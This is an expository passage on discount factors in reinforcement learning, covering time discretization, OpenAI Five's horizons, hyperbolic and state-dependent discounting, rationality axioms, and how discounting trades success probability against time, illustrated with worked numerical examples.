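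When steps vary in length, the convention about the first reward matters. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the usual definition of the return gives this reward full weight, while the corresponding sum in continuous time would multiply it by γ^Δ, where Δ is the length of the first step. The difference is harmless only if this factor is the same for every policy. If an agent can complete a task in one long action, the usual definition gives the reward the same weight whether the action takes 2 seconds or 30.

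In *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to guide a simulated space shuttle during re-entry. At each decision, the agent chose a manoeuvre and how long to continue it, from 2 to 30 seconds. They made use of the fact that the discount applied once per decision, regardless of the manoeuvre's length. If the only reward comes at the end, the agent can increase its return by making fewer decisions and continuing each manoeuvre for longer.

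Discounting once per decision favors flights with fewer decisions, which are not necessarily shorter. With γ = 0.9999, the value Williams and colleagues used, a 1,200-second flight with 2-second actions takes 600 decisions, and a reward of 1 at the end is worth 0.942 at the start. A 2,400-second flight with 30-second actions takes only 80 decisions, so the same reward is worth 0.992 even though the flight lasts twice as long. If the discount were applied once per second instead, the shorter flight would always have the higher value when the final rewards were equal.

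Williams and colleagues welcomed this effect because longer actions carry the agent further through the range of possible situations, which helps it explore. Their agents tended to choose long actions, except where the path needed fine adjustment, such as near the end. In a task to travel as far north as possible, the better of the two versions reached a latitude of 31.05 degrees, compared with 26.39 degrees for an agent that chose a new action every 2 seconds. This comparison does not show how much the discount contributed, because all the agents had the same γ and they differed in other ways. The effect of the discount was small at γ = 0.9999, and Williams and colleagues kept γ below 1 only "by convention".

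The same choice arises for language models, where a step can be a *token*, one unit of generated text, or a *turn*, one round of model output and tool response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual description of their training, in which each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus all the text so far. The survey reports that nearly all training frameworks use γ = 1, so the length of a response has no effect on the return from a final reward. With γ = 0.99, the half-life would be 69 tokens, or a few sentences, and the reward for a correct answer after 2,000 tokens would shrink to about two billionths of its undiscounted value.

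Suppose a model can solve a programming task in 4 turns of 500 tokens or in 10 turns of 100 tokens. With a discount of 0.9999 per token, the first solution is worth 0.819 and the second 0.905. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, the first is worth 0.815 and the second 0.599. The two discounts have roughly the same strength for turns of 500 tokens, since 0.9999^500 is about 0.951, but they favour different solutions. Discounting per token favours writing less, while discounting per turn favours fitting more into each turn, much as the shuttle agent gains from longer manoeuvres.

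Discounting per turn or per token doesn't account for waiting time. Starting a test program that runs for ten minutes counts as one turn and perhaps a few dozen tokens, the same as starting one that finishes in a second. To include that time, a designer would have to discount by the second.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, a set of neural networks that OpenAI trained to play the five-against-five video game Dota 2, is a well-documented case of a changing horizon. A game lasts about 45 minutes. The networks acted on every fourth frame, or once every 0.133 seconds, which makes roughly 20,000 steps per game. With γ = 0.99, the half-life would have been 9 seconds.

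OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ during training from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes. The announcement gave the longest half-lives in earlier papers as 0.5 seconds for the PPO algorithm and 4.4 seconds for Rainbow. The full account, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), gives effective horizons in game time, calculated as the length of a step divided by 1−γ. These are about 1.4 times as long as half-lives for the same γ. The table converts both sets of figures to the same measure.

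| Training run | γ | Effective horizon | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 announcement, initial value | 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds |
| 2018 announcement, raised value | 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Agent used to test longer horizons | 0.9993 | 3 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Rerun, raised value | 0.9996 | 6 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| OpenAI Five, final value | 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes |

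*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) also gives the final value, as 1 − 1/6300. According to the paper, the purpose was to shift weight from short-term gains, such as collecting gold, towards destroying towers and winning. At the start of a 45-minute game, a reward for winning is worth about 4 per cent of its face value under the final γ, but far less than a billionth under γ = 0.998. The paper also reports that training passed error signals back through only 16 steps of the networks' memory, or 2.1 seconds of play, so the horizon was hundreds of times longer than this window.

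To measure the effect of the horizon, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training copies of it with several different horizons. They then played each copy against the agent as it was before the extra training. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, with diminishing gains, up to the longest they tried, which was in the range of 6 to 12 minutes. Extra training alone does not explain the difference, because one copy kept the 180-second horizon.

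A second training run, called Rerun, used the final version of the game and the networks from the start, and raised the horizon from 180 seconds to only 360. It still won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five, and Berner and colleagues concluded that the original run's increase from 360 to 840 seconds had not been important. Rerun had other advantages, such as avoiding months of changes to the game and the networks, so the longer horizon may have helped the original run a little, but it was clearly not necessary for that level of play.

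The agent's style of play also changed. Early in training it favoured large group fights over gathering resources, which led either to wins in under 20 minutes or to long defeats. Later it gathered more resources when it was behind. A longer horizon might produce this change, but the agent was also becoming more skilled, and Berner and colleagues did not test the cause. In Dota 2, unlike in a simple goal-reaching task, the agent received rewards throughout the game, so a higher γ changed the balance between early and late rewards as well as the penalty for delay.

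### Discount factors that vary with the state

OpenAI's researchers changed γ over time, but at any given time they used the same value for every situation in the game. In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead train a small network to choose γ for each state, between 0.900 and 0.999, which correspond to effective horizons of 10 and 1,000 steps. They aim to make learning more accurate by relying less on estimates of future value where those estimates are poor.

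Learning algorithms compare the value of the current state with the next reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, and try to reduce the mismatch. A network that chooses γ by the same criterion can reduce the mismatch without learning anything about the task, because lowering γ gives the uncertain estimate less weight. When Wang and colleagues tried a version of this method that checked the mismatch on separate data, the average γ fell to the minimum of 0.900 in all three test tasks. They solved this by comparing the one-step estimate with the rewards over several steps, calculated with a separate discount factor that the network can't directly alter.

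In a task with a simulated humanoid robot, this raised the average score of one standard algorithm from 5,371 with a fixed γ to 6,908. In a navigation task, the same algorithm's score rose only from 27.8 to 28.3, a gain smaller than the reported spread of either result. The method also beat a fixed-γ version in a four-week trial on the platform of JD Logistics, a subsidiary of the Chinese company JD.com, where several of the paper's authors work.

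A γ that varies between states can represent a world that is more likely to end in some states than in others, which a constant γ cannot. It also changes the pressure towards speed, because a goal reward R is multiplied by the discount factors of all the states along the way. A two-step route through states with γ = 0.9 is worth 0.81R, while a ten-step route through states with γ = 0.999 is worth about 0.99R, so the agent prefers the longer route.

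## When an agent takes a smaller reward sooner

At any discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the robot prefers the 10-step route to its charger over the 20-step route, because both lead to the same reward. The exact value of γ matters when a larger reward takes longer to reach. An agent's *patience* is the extra delay it will accept for a larger reward that is certain to arrive. Robots with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.995 take the same route to a given charger, but if the better of two chargers is further away, they may head for different ones.

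### How much more a later reward must pay

Suppose an agent can have a reward r after t steps or a larger reward R after t + d steps. Waiting is better if

γ^(t+d) R > γ^t r, which simplifies to R/r > γ^(−d)

The larger reward must therefore exceed the smaller by a factor above γ^(−d). The delay t cancels because it applies to both rewards.

| Extra wait | Factor needed at γ = 0.9 | Factor needed at γ = 0.99 | Factor needed at γ = 0.999 |
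|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 2.87 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 50 steps | 194 | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| 100 steps | about 38,000 | 2.73 | 1.11 |

Solving for d gives the longest wait the agent accepts, which is the half-life times the base-2 logarithm of R/r. The agent will wait up to one half-life for a reward twice as large and up to two half-lives for a reward four times as large.

Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1 in 10 steps and a reward of 2 in 100 steps. At γ = 0.99 these are worth 0.904 and 0.732, so the agent takes the smaller reward. At γ = 0.995 they are worth 0.951 and 1.212, so it waits for the larger one. The two are worth the same when γ^90 = 1/2, at γ ≈ 0.9923. A designer who lowers γ from 0.995 to 0.99 to speed up the agent will see it finish in 10 steps instead of 100, but only because it has switched to a task with half the reward.

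Taking the smaller reward sooner is sensible if the agent can start again after each reward, because it can collect ten small rewards in the time it takes to collect one large one. In a task that happens only once, the agent gets a reward of 1 when it could have had 2.

### Tasks not worth starting

Now suppose a task requires effort that gives an immediate reward of −0.5, followed by a reward of 1 after n steps. The return is γ^n − 0.5, which is positive only if the later reward comes within one half-life, or about 69 steps at γ = 0.99. If doing nothing has a return of 0, the agent should refuse any slower task of this kind.

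Stronger discounting can therefore stop work instead of speeding it up. Suppose the agent can finish the task in 50 steps or in 60. At γ = 0.99, the faster method has a return of 0.105 and the slower one 0.047, so the agent works fast. At γ = 0.98, the returns are −0.136 and −0.202, both worse than doing nothing, so the agent does nothing. Lowering γ increases the faster method's advantage as a share of its return until γ reaches about 0.986, below which the agent no longer does the task.

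The timing of the effort matters as well as its size. If the effort comes one step before the reward, the return is positive at every γ above 0.5, however far away both are. Discounting deters work that requires effort long before it brings benefits, such as building a tool before using it. Once the agent has made the early effort, it has no reason to stop, because only the reward remains.

### Quick and adequate or slow and better

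The indifference condition also applies to the quality of work. Suppose a cleaning robot can give a floor a quick wash in 20 steps for a reward of 0.8, or a thorough wash in 60 steps for a reward of 1. The thorough wash's reward is 1.25 times as large, which justifies the 40 extra steps only if γ is above about 0.9944. At γ = 0.99 the robot chooses the quick wash, and it would switch only if the reward for the thorough wash were more than about 1.5 times the reward for the quick one.

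Now suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 if the floor passes an inspection, and both washes pass. The ratio of the rewards is 1, while γ^(−40) is above 1 for every γ below 1, so the quick wash has the higher discounted return. Raising γ towards 1 shrinks this advantage but can't reverse it, and at γ = 1 the two washes tie.

The same applies to a language model that earns a reward of 1 when its program passes a set of tests. If a hurried program and a carefully designed one both pass, the one that takes fewer steps earns the higher discounted reward. To encourage slower work, the designer has to reward something it does better, for example by adding tests that the hurried program fails.

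### Preferences that reverse as time passes

*Exponential* or *geometric* discounting multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay. An exponential discounter choosing between a reward of 1 at time t and 1.1 at time t+1 waits if γ is above 1/1.1, or about 0.909, whatever the value of t. If it plans in advance to wait for the 1.1, it will therefore still choose to wait at time t.

People often choose differently. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, imagine a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money now, but would choose the larger sum if the offer were for 365 or 366 days from now. *Hyperbolic* discounting, which multiplies a reward after t steps by 1/(1+kt) for some positive k, can produce this pattern. The larger reward is better if

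1.1/(1 + k(t+1)) > 1/(1 + kt), which simplifies to t > 10 − 1/k

With k = 1, the agent takes the reward of 1 if t is below 9 and waits for the reward of 1.1 if t is above 9. If it chooses afresh each day, it plans to wait while the rewards are months away, then switches to the smaller one in the last days. With k below 0.1 it always waits, so hyperbolic discounting does not reverse every choice.

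In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that if a reward's weight depends only on its delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals. Let w(n) be the weight on a reward n steps away. After one step the same reward is n−1 steps away and has weight w(n−1). To rule out reversals, that step must multiply the weights on all future rewards by the same number. The ratio w(n)/w(n−1) must then be the same for every n, and if that ratio is γ, w(n) is γ^n w(0).

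Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended the result to discounting that changes with the agent's age. Such an agent keeps its plans if its weights on future rewards stay in the same proportions as it gets older. This holds for an agent with a fixed final date, but not for one that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead. In their example, an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 on the first step, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third, and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next always plans to collect on the next step, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 on the third step.

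An agent that can predict its own changes of mind can plan around them. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes a smoker who keeps putting off quitting and so never quits. In the paper, a "sophisticated" agent instead looks for a plan that none of its future selves would want to abandon. Lattimore and Hutter's example has two such plans, collecting on odd steps and collecting on even steps. The first yields 1/2 and the second 2/3, so the agent also needs a way to choose between them.

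Hyperbolic discounting has a rational basis, which Fedus and colleagues take from a 1998 paper by Peter Sozou. A known, constant risk that the world will end produces exponential discounting. If the agent doesn't know the risk, it has to average over the possible rates. When these follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of surviving t steps is 1/(1+kt). The longer the agent survives, the more likely it is that the risk is low, and after t steps its estimate of the rate has fallen from k to k/(1+kt). In the same way, someone who has waited 365 days for the stranger's money has good reason to trust the promise for one more day.

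### Training agents to discount hyperbolically

Fedus and colleagues built an agent that discounts hyperbolically, using ordinary exponential values. For k = 1, averaging γ^t over all values of γ from 0 to 1 gives the hyperbolic discount 1/(1+t). Their agent learns values for several discount factors at once and combines them in a weighted sum that approximates the hyperbolic value.

They first tested it in Pathworld, a task in which the agent chooses one path. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end, and each episode has its own hidden level of risk. With k = 0.05, a reward of 4 after 16 steps and a reward of 5 after 25 steps are tied for best, each worth about 2.22. An agent with γ = 0.9 would choose a reward of 2 after 4 steps. With γ = 0.975, the agent chose a best path but misjudged the values of the paths. The hyperbolic estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002,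 compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single γ.

The benefit was less clear in Atari video games. The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a standard algorithm, on 14 of 19 games. But another agent, which learned the same set of values but acted only on those for one discount factor, did about as well. Fedus and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from learning over several horizons, not from acting on hyperbolic preferences.

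Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, objected that this method gives the agent a fixed policy, which can't represent preferences that change over time. Suppose the agent is in a state where it can take 1 now or 1.1 on the next step, with k = 1. If it counts delay from the present, the options are worth 1 and 0.55, and it takes the 1 whenever it reaches that state. If it counts from the start of the episode and has already taken 365 steps, the weights are 1/366 and 1/367, so it should wait. To follow the plan that was best at the start, the agent needs to know how much time has passed. An exponential discounter doesn't, because the ratio between the two weights is γ on either count. (Pathworld could not expose the problem, since the agent makes its only choice at the start.)

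Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, repeat the objection and call the fixed policy theoretically incoherent. Their agent also learns values for several discount factors, but gives more weight to the higher ones as an episode goes on. In tests on 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game, it scored higher than the earlier approach on 39, with a median improvement of 18 per cent. Giving the earlier kind of agent the elapsed time as an input did not eliminate the difference.

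The result supports the view that an agent that discounts hyperbolically should track elapsed time from the start. It doesn't show that hyperbolic discounting is better than exponential discounting, which Moghimi and colleagues did not set out to test. Shifting weight to the higher discount factors also lengthens the agent's horizon, so some of the gain may have come from greater patience late in the game.

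Another of their experiments comes closer to a choice between a small early reward and a large late one. An agent invests money and can spend it on a goal halfway through or on a more expensive one at the end. When the late goal was worth twice as much, the hyperbolic agent was much more likely than the exponential one to buy the early goal. Moghimi and colleagues read this as a preference reversal. But a lower γ would also push the exponential agent towards the early goal, so the hyperbolic agent could simply be less patient.

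### What rationality requires

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) uses seven axioms to examine whether a rational agent has to discount at all and, if so, whether γ has to be constant. The agent compares *prospects*, each made up of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Pitis assumes that the agent's preferences don't depend on the time or on how it reached the state. If they do, the designer can add the relevant history to the state. The axioms are as follows.

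1. *Asymmetry.* The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
2. *Negative transitivity.* If it does not prefer A to B, and does not prefer B to C, then it does not prefer A to C.
3. *Independence.* If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
4. *Continuity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, then A with a small enough chance of C instead is still better than B, and C with a small enough chance of A instead is still worse than B.
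5. *Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.* If two policies lead to exactly the same behaviour from a state, the agent is indifferent between them there, even if they differ in situations that can never arise.
6. *Dynamic consistency.* The agent ranks its plans for the next step onwards in the same order before and after it takes the current action.
7. *Horizon continuity.* If the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows.

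The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. They imply that the agent's preferences can be described by giving each prospect a number, its utility, and ranking gambles by their average utility. The sixth then links one step to the next. Utilities before and after an action must rank all plans, and all gambles between plans, in the same order. Two utility scales that do this can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Therefore

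utility before the action = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) × average utility after the action

The constant R(s,a) acts as the reward for taking action a in state s, and the multiplier Γ(s,a) acts as the discount factor.

So far the multiplier only has to be positive. Discounting comes from the seventh axiom, which requires the effect of changes far in the future to shrink towards zero. In an endless task, the multipliers must therefore reduce the weight of the future in the long run. A task that ends can satisfy the axiom with γ = 1, because nothing after the end affects the utility. So a robot whose task ends after it charges once can be rational in this sense without caring how soon it reaches the charger.

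Nor do the axioms make the multiplier the same for every state and action. A single γ is a further assumption, and Pitis gives an example of preferences that it can't represent. An agent walks forever along a cliff with a low, a middle and a high path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The designer assigns these utilities:

| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 |
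| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 |
| Start on the middle path and jump down at once | 80 |
| Start on the middle path and jump down after one step | 70 |
| Start on the high path and jump down twice at once | 70 |
| Start on the high path, take one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

With a fixed γ, one step on the middle path followed by a jump is worth the reward for that step plus 80γ. This total has to equal 70, so the reward is 70 − 80γ. Similarly, the reward for a step on the high path has to be 60 − 70γ. The middle path therefore earns 10(1−γ) more per step, and over an endless walk the discounted sum of that difference is 10. Staying on the middle path forever is worth 10 more than staying on the high path at every γ below 1, although the designer valued the high path 50 above the middle one. The conflict disappears if the multiplier can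 vary between moves, for example 0.5 for a step on the high path, 0.875 for a step on the middle path and 0.9 for all other moves.

The multiplier can even be above 1 at some steps, which increases the weight of whatever follows, whereas ordinary discounting reduces it. Pitis changes the example so that half the time, an agent trying to stay on the high path slips to the middle path. With a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 1.2 for each attempt, the utility of trying to stay there is still finite, at 182.5, because the agent is certain to slip eventually.

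*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) builds on this work but keeps the multiplier between 0 and 1. Its additional axiom specifies how much an extra step at the start reduces the difference in utility between any two futures. If the multiplier is always 1, an agent facing two equally likely futures is indifferent to which one the step delays, even if it strongly prefers one of them. A constant γ is the special case in which every step reduces the difference by the same proportion.

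### The case for a fixed discount factor

A fixed γ is still a reasonable default. Pitis proves that ordinary tasks with a constant γ below 1 satisfy all seven axioms, so using a constant γ isn't irrational. It also prevents preference reversals without requiring the agent to keep track of time. Lattimore and Hutter point out that it keeps the mathematics simple, too. A separate multiplier for every state and action would be hard to specify well, because small errors matter. Pitis notes that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by more than 10 per cent.

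A designer can often get the desired choice by changing the rewards instead. In the choice between 1 in 10 steps and 2 in 100, an agent with γ = 0.99 will wait if the larger reward is raised to 2.5. Pitis proves a general version of this for any preferences that satisfy the axioms and have a best policy. For any fixed γ below 1, exactly one reward function makes that policy best and gives every action the right value when the agent follows the best policy afterwards.

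However, the designer can calculate that reward function only if they already know the utility of the best policy from every state. The guarantee also does not cover the ranking of worse policies. In the cliff example with γ = 0.9, the rewards correctly lead the agent to jump down to the low path as soon as it can. But under these rewards, staying on the middle path forever has a value of −20 and staying on the high path has a value of −30, while the designer gave them utilities of 0 and 50. If the agent never discovers during training that it can jump down, it will prefer the middle path, which the designer considers the worst of the three.

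## How much failure an agent will risk to save time

So far, patience has meant waiting for a larger reward that is certain to arrive. If the 10-step route to the charger crosses a gap the robot may fall into, as in an earlier example, the robot has to weigh time against its chance of arriving, and the discount factor γ also governs this choice.

### The exchange rate between reliability and time

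Suppose a shortcut takes T steps and succeeds with probability p, and a safe route takes d steps more and always succeeds. Failure pays nothing. The shortcut is worth pγ^T R and the safe route γ^(T+d) R. Dividing both by γ^T R shows that the shortcut is better if

p > γ^d

The agent therefore accepts any failure rate below 1 − γ^d.

| Steps saved | Failure accepted at γ = 0.9 | Failure accepted at γ = 0.99 | Failure accepted at γ = 0.999 |
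|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 63% | 9.5% |

To save one half-life, which is 69 steps at γ = 0.99, the agent will fail up to half the time.

The length of the shortcut, T, cancels, so at γ = 0.99 the agent will take the same 9 per cent risk to save 10 steps on a 2,000-step job as on a 20-step job. Many people would take that risk only on the 20-step job.

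If the safe route succeeds only with probability q, the condition becomes p/q > γ^d, so the agent's choice depends on the proportion of its successes that it would lose. At γ = 0.99, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of success on the safe route will take a route 10 steps shorter if its chance of success there is above about 45.2 per cent.

The size of the reward cancels too, so a designer whose robot keeps falling into the gap can't make it more careful by raising the reward for charging.

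A penalty for failure does make the robot more careful. Suppose a fall costs F, charged at the moment when the robot would have arrived. The shortcut is then worth γ^T (pR − (1−p)F), and the highest failure rate the robot accepts becomes

(1 − γ^d) × R/(R + F)

At γ = 0.99, a failure penalty F as large as the reward R halves the highest risk of failure the robot will accept to save 10 steps, from 9.6 to 4.8 per cent. A penalty nine times as large as the reward cuts it to just under 1 per cent. Once there is a penalty, the size of the reward matters. Raising R while F stays fixed makes the robot accept more risk, the opposite of what the designer hoped for.

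The penalty also has to come promptly. If a penalty equal to the reward arrives 100 steps late, discounting shrinks it to 37 per cent of its size, and the limit falls only to 7.0 per cent. (Penalties have the side effect described earlier: an agent that expects to fail gains by stalling.)

### When a check is worth the time

The same arithmetic decides whether an agent checks its work. Suppose it has a draft that will pass inspection with probability 0.80, and that 20 more steps of checking would raise this to 0.95. The check is worth the time if

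0.95 γ^20 > 0.80, which simplifies to γ > 0.9914

At γ = 0.99, the checked draft is worth 0.777 and the unchecked one 0.800, so the agent submits without checking. At γ = 0.995, the checked draft is worth 0.859, so the agent checks first. For this gain in reliability, an agent with γ = 0.99 would spend at most 17 steps on checking, and one with γ = 0.999 would spend up to 171.

Now suppose the agent improves until 90 per cent of its drafts are good. The check, which catches three quarters of the bad drafts, would raise its success rate to 97.5 per cent, but this is worth 20 steps only if γ is above about 0.9960. An agent with γ = 0.995 will therefore stop checking, and its success rate will fall from 95 per cent to 90 per cent even though its drafts have improved. The agent is maximising its return correctly in both cases, although a designer might suspect a fault in the training.

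A penalty for failure also helps here. If a failed inspection scores −1 instead of 0, the original unchecked draft is worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 and the checked draft is worth 0.90 γ^20. The threshold for γ drops to about 0.980, so the agent with γ = 0.99 now checks.

### Gambles over how long a job takes

Some failures only delay the robot. Suppose it can try a gate that is open with probability 0.5. If the gate is open, the robot reaches the charger in 1 step. If it is shut, the robot has to turn back and needs 21 steps in all. This route takes 11 steps on average, while another route always takes 10.

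| γ | Value of trying the gate | Value of the certain route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.505 | 0.349 |
| 0.99 | 0.900 | 0.904 |

The robot tries the gate at γ = 0.9, although this is slower on average, and takes the certain route at γ = 0.99. Its choice changes at γ ≈ 0.980.

The robot gambles because γ^T is a *convex* function of T: it falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Finishing early therefore gains more than finishing equally late loses. To prove this, compare T steps for certain with an even chance of T − k or T + k steps:

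(γ^(T−k) + γ^(T+k))/2 − γ^T = γ^(T−k) (1 − γ^k)²/2

The right-hand side is positive for every γ between 0 and 1, so the gamble always has the higher expected discounted return when the average durations are equal. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about convex functions, extends this to any spread of durations, since it implies that the average of γ^T is never less than γ raised to the average of T. Because the gamble has an advantage at equal averages, it can still have the higher return when its average duration is somewhat longer.

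If the world has a 10 per cent chance of ending at each step, the robot has a 50.5 per cent chance of reaching the charger before the world ends if it goes through the gate, and a 34.9 per cent chance if it takes the certain route. The world will probably end before step 10 anyway, so the robot loses little by risking a much later arrival.

How much is the gamble worth in steps? The certain duration with the same value is ln(average of γ^T) / ln γ. For the gate this is 6.5 steps at γ = 0.9, 10.5 at γ = 0.99 and 10.95 at γ = 0.999. When the effective horizon is long compared with the spread of durations, a simple approximation holds:

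equivalent duration ≈ average duration − variance / (2 × effective horizon)

The gate's delay has a variance of 100, so at γ = 0.99 the robot values the uncertainty as much as saving half a step. This changes its choice only when two routes are nearly tied.

Convexity has a large effect only when the agent discounts steeply over the time the task takes. Koenig's (1997) thesis on robot planning, *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, gives an example with five blocks, each black or white. The robot has to build a stack of a black, a white and a black block. Painting a block takes three minutes and always works. Moving a block onto another takes one minute, but the robot drops it on the table nine times in ten.

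The robot can finish in exactly six minutes by painting two blocks. Two other plans, which rely on moving blocks, take 19.3 and 21 minutes on average, but either can succeed in three minutes with luck. If we convert Koenig's results to a discount factor γ per minute, the six-minute plan is best whenever γ is above about 0.39. Below that, the robot should choose the plan that averages 19.3 minutes, and below about 0.01, the one that averages 21. At a γ of 0.39, a reward loses half its value every 44 seconds, so the robot must discount very heavily before it should give up the certain six-minute plan for one that takes about three times as long on average.

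### Neutral about return, but not about time

An obvious objection is that an agent that maximises its expected return is risk-neutral by definition, so it can't favour gambles. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (Liu and Koenig, 2005) describes attitudes to risk using a *utility function*, which converts a total reward into a measure of how much the decision maker values it. If the function is a straight line, the decision maker is risk-neutral and cares only about the average reward. Someone with a concave function is risk-averse, like a person who buys insurance, and someone with a convex function is risk-seeking, like a person who plays the lottery. Offered $4.5 million for certain or an even chance of $10 million or nothing, a risk-neutral person takes the gamble because it averages $5 million, but many people would take the certain $4.5 million.

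The discounting agent is risk-neutral about its return, so it is indifferent between a certain return of 0.5 and an even chance of 1 or 0. But the designer usually cares about how long jobs take and how many of them succeed. Because the return is a convex function of time, the agent is risk-seeking about the number of steps a job takes. It also accepts a lower success rate whenever doing so saves enough time.

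Koenig proved that discounting a goal reward matches one particular utility function exactly. Score each attempt at −1 per step, so that an attempt of T steps has a total of −T, and let the utility of a total w be (1/γ)^w. The utility of the attempt is then

(1/γ)^(−T) = γ^T

This is a convex exponential function of the total, and its average is the expected discounted return for R = 1. An attempt that never reaches the goal has a utility of 0, the same as its discounted return. Failing is therefore equivalent to taking forever, and a shortcut that may fail is a gamble in which one possible duration is infinite. The equivalence depends on applying the utility function before averaging. A robot that minimised its average number of steps would take the certain 10-step route, because any chance of failure would make the shortcut's average infinite.

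Koenig thinks that this interpretation of discounting fits more agents than the two standard ones, because robots usually can't earn interest and don't risk dying after every action. That is a good reason to doubt the standard interpretations of a given γ. It is less clear that the new one describes what designers want, since a designer may set γ to 0.99 just to make an algorithm converge, without having decided that the robot should favor gambles with its time.

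Exponential functions have a practical advantage. According to Koenig, Muise and Sanner in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, they are the only non-linear utility functions for which the best action depends on the current state alone. As in the choice between rewards, the time already spent scales every option by the same factor, so the agent can ignore it. With any other non-linear function, the time already spent can change the best action.

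The drawback of an exponential function is that it has only one adjustable number. Koenig and colleagues point out that it can't represent someone whose attitude to risk changes with wealth, or a realistic deadline, where the utility is 1 up to a certain time and 0 afterwards. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) recommends a deadline objective to risk-averse planners, who would maximise the probability of reaching the target within a given length. Whether this produces caution depends on the length. With a limit of 10 steps, the robot takes the certain route, which always arrives in time. With a limit of 5 steps, the certain route is too long, so the robot tries the gate, which gives it a 50 per cent chance of arriving in time.

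### Separate settings for time and risk

When γ is the only setting, a designer can't change the agent's attitude to risk without also changing its patience. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 stops the robot from trying the gate, but it also increases the effective horizon from 10 steps to 100. The algorithm by Moghimi and colleagues lets the designer choose a *risk measure* separately from the discount function. The agent then maximises this measure instead of the average return.

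One such measure is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Suppose that share is 10 per cent, γ is 0.99, and the robot falls into the gap on 8 per cent of its trips by the 10-step route. The short route then returns 0.92 × 0.904 = 0.832 on average, while the long route always returns 0.818, so a robot that maximises average discounted return risks the gap. But four-fifths of the worst 10 per cent of short-route trips end in the gap, so their average return is only 0.181, and a robot that maximises CVaR takes the long route. If neither route had a gap, it would still take the shorter one.

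If CVaR averages over the worst share τ of attempts, the robot accepts a failure rate of up to τ(1 − γ^d) when the alternative is certain. With τ = 0.1, this is a tenth of the ordinary limit, the same as with a penalty nine times the size of the reward. CVaR also removes the robot's preference for uncertain durations. At γ = 0.9, the worst tenth of attempts at the gate all take 21 steps and return 0.109, compared with 0.349 for the certain route.

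In tasks with many rewards, the agent needs more information to apply such a measure. Moghimi and colleagues train a neural network to predict the whole distribution of returns for each action, not just the average. The network's input includes the time and a rescaled running total of the rewards so far, which they call the *stock*. The agent needs the stock to distinguish a loss that would turn a good episode into one of the worst from a loss that would make it only slightly less good. A further search finds the starting value of the stock that best fits the chosen measure. For CVaR, this amounts to finding the dividing line between the worst outcomes and the rest. Liu and Koenig had avoided discounting in their work on risk because combining it with a non-linear utility function can mean that no policy that stays the same over time is optimal. Including the time and the stock deals with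 this but makes the problem larger.

Moghimi and colleagues tested both settings on the investment task described earlier, in which the early goal costs 100 and the late one 150. Each period, the agent also chooses among 15 portfolios, from mostly bonds to mostly shares. They varied the discounting, the risk measure, the value of the late goal and the number of periods. The table gives the results for 30 periods, with the late goal worth twice as much as the early one.

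| Quantity maximised | Discounting | Bought the early goal | Bought the late goal | Average undiscounted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 22.8% | 73.7% | 1,702 |
| Average | γ = 0.99 | 27.5% | 69.8% | 1,670 |
| Average | Hyperbolic | 43.8% | 58.7% | 1,612 |
| Worst tenth (CVaR) | None | 88.9% | 6.2% | 1,014 |
| Worst tenth (CVaR) | Hyperbolic | 84.2% | 8.7% | 1,015 |

The risk measure changed the agent's behaviour far more than discounting did. Without discounting, the risk-averse agent bought the early goal nearly four times as often as the risk-neutral one. It invested more conservatively, which raised its chance of affording the early goal from 77.0 to 89.5 per cent, and it bought that goal almost every time it could. Its average utility fell by 40 per cent.

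This agent gave early and late rewards equal weight, but an observer who saw only its purchases might conclude that it was very impatient. A preference for early rewards is therefore poor evidence of a low γ unless the later reward is certain.

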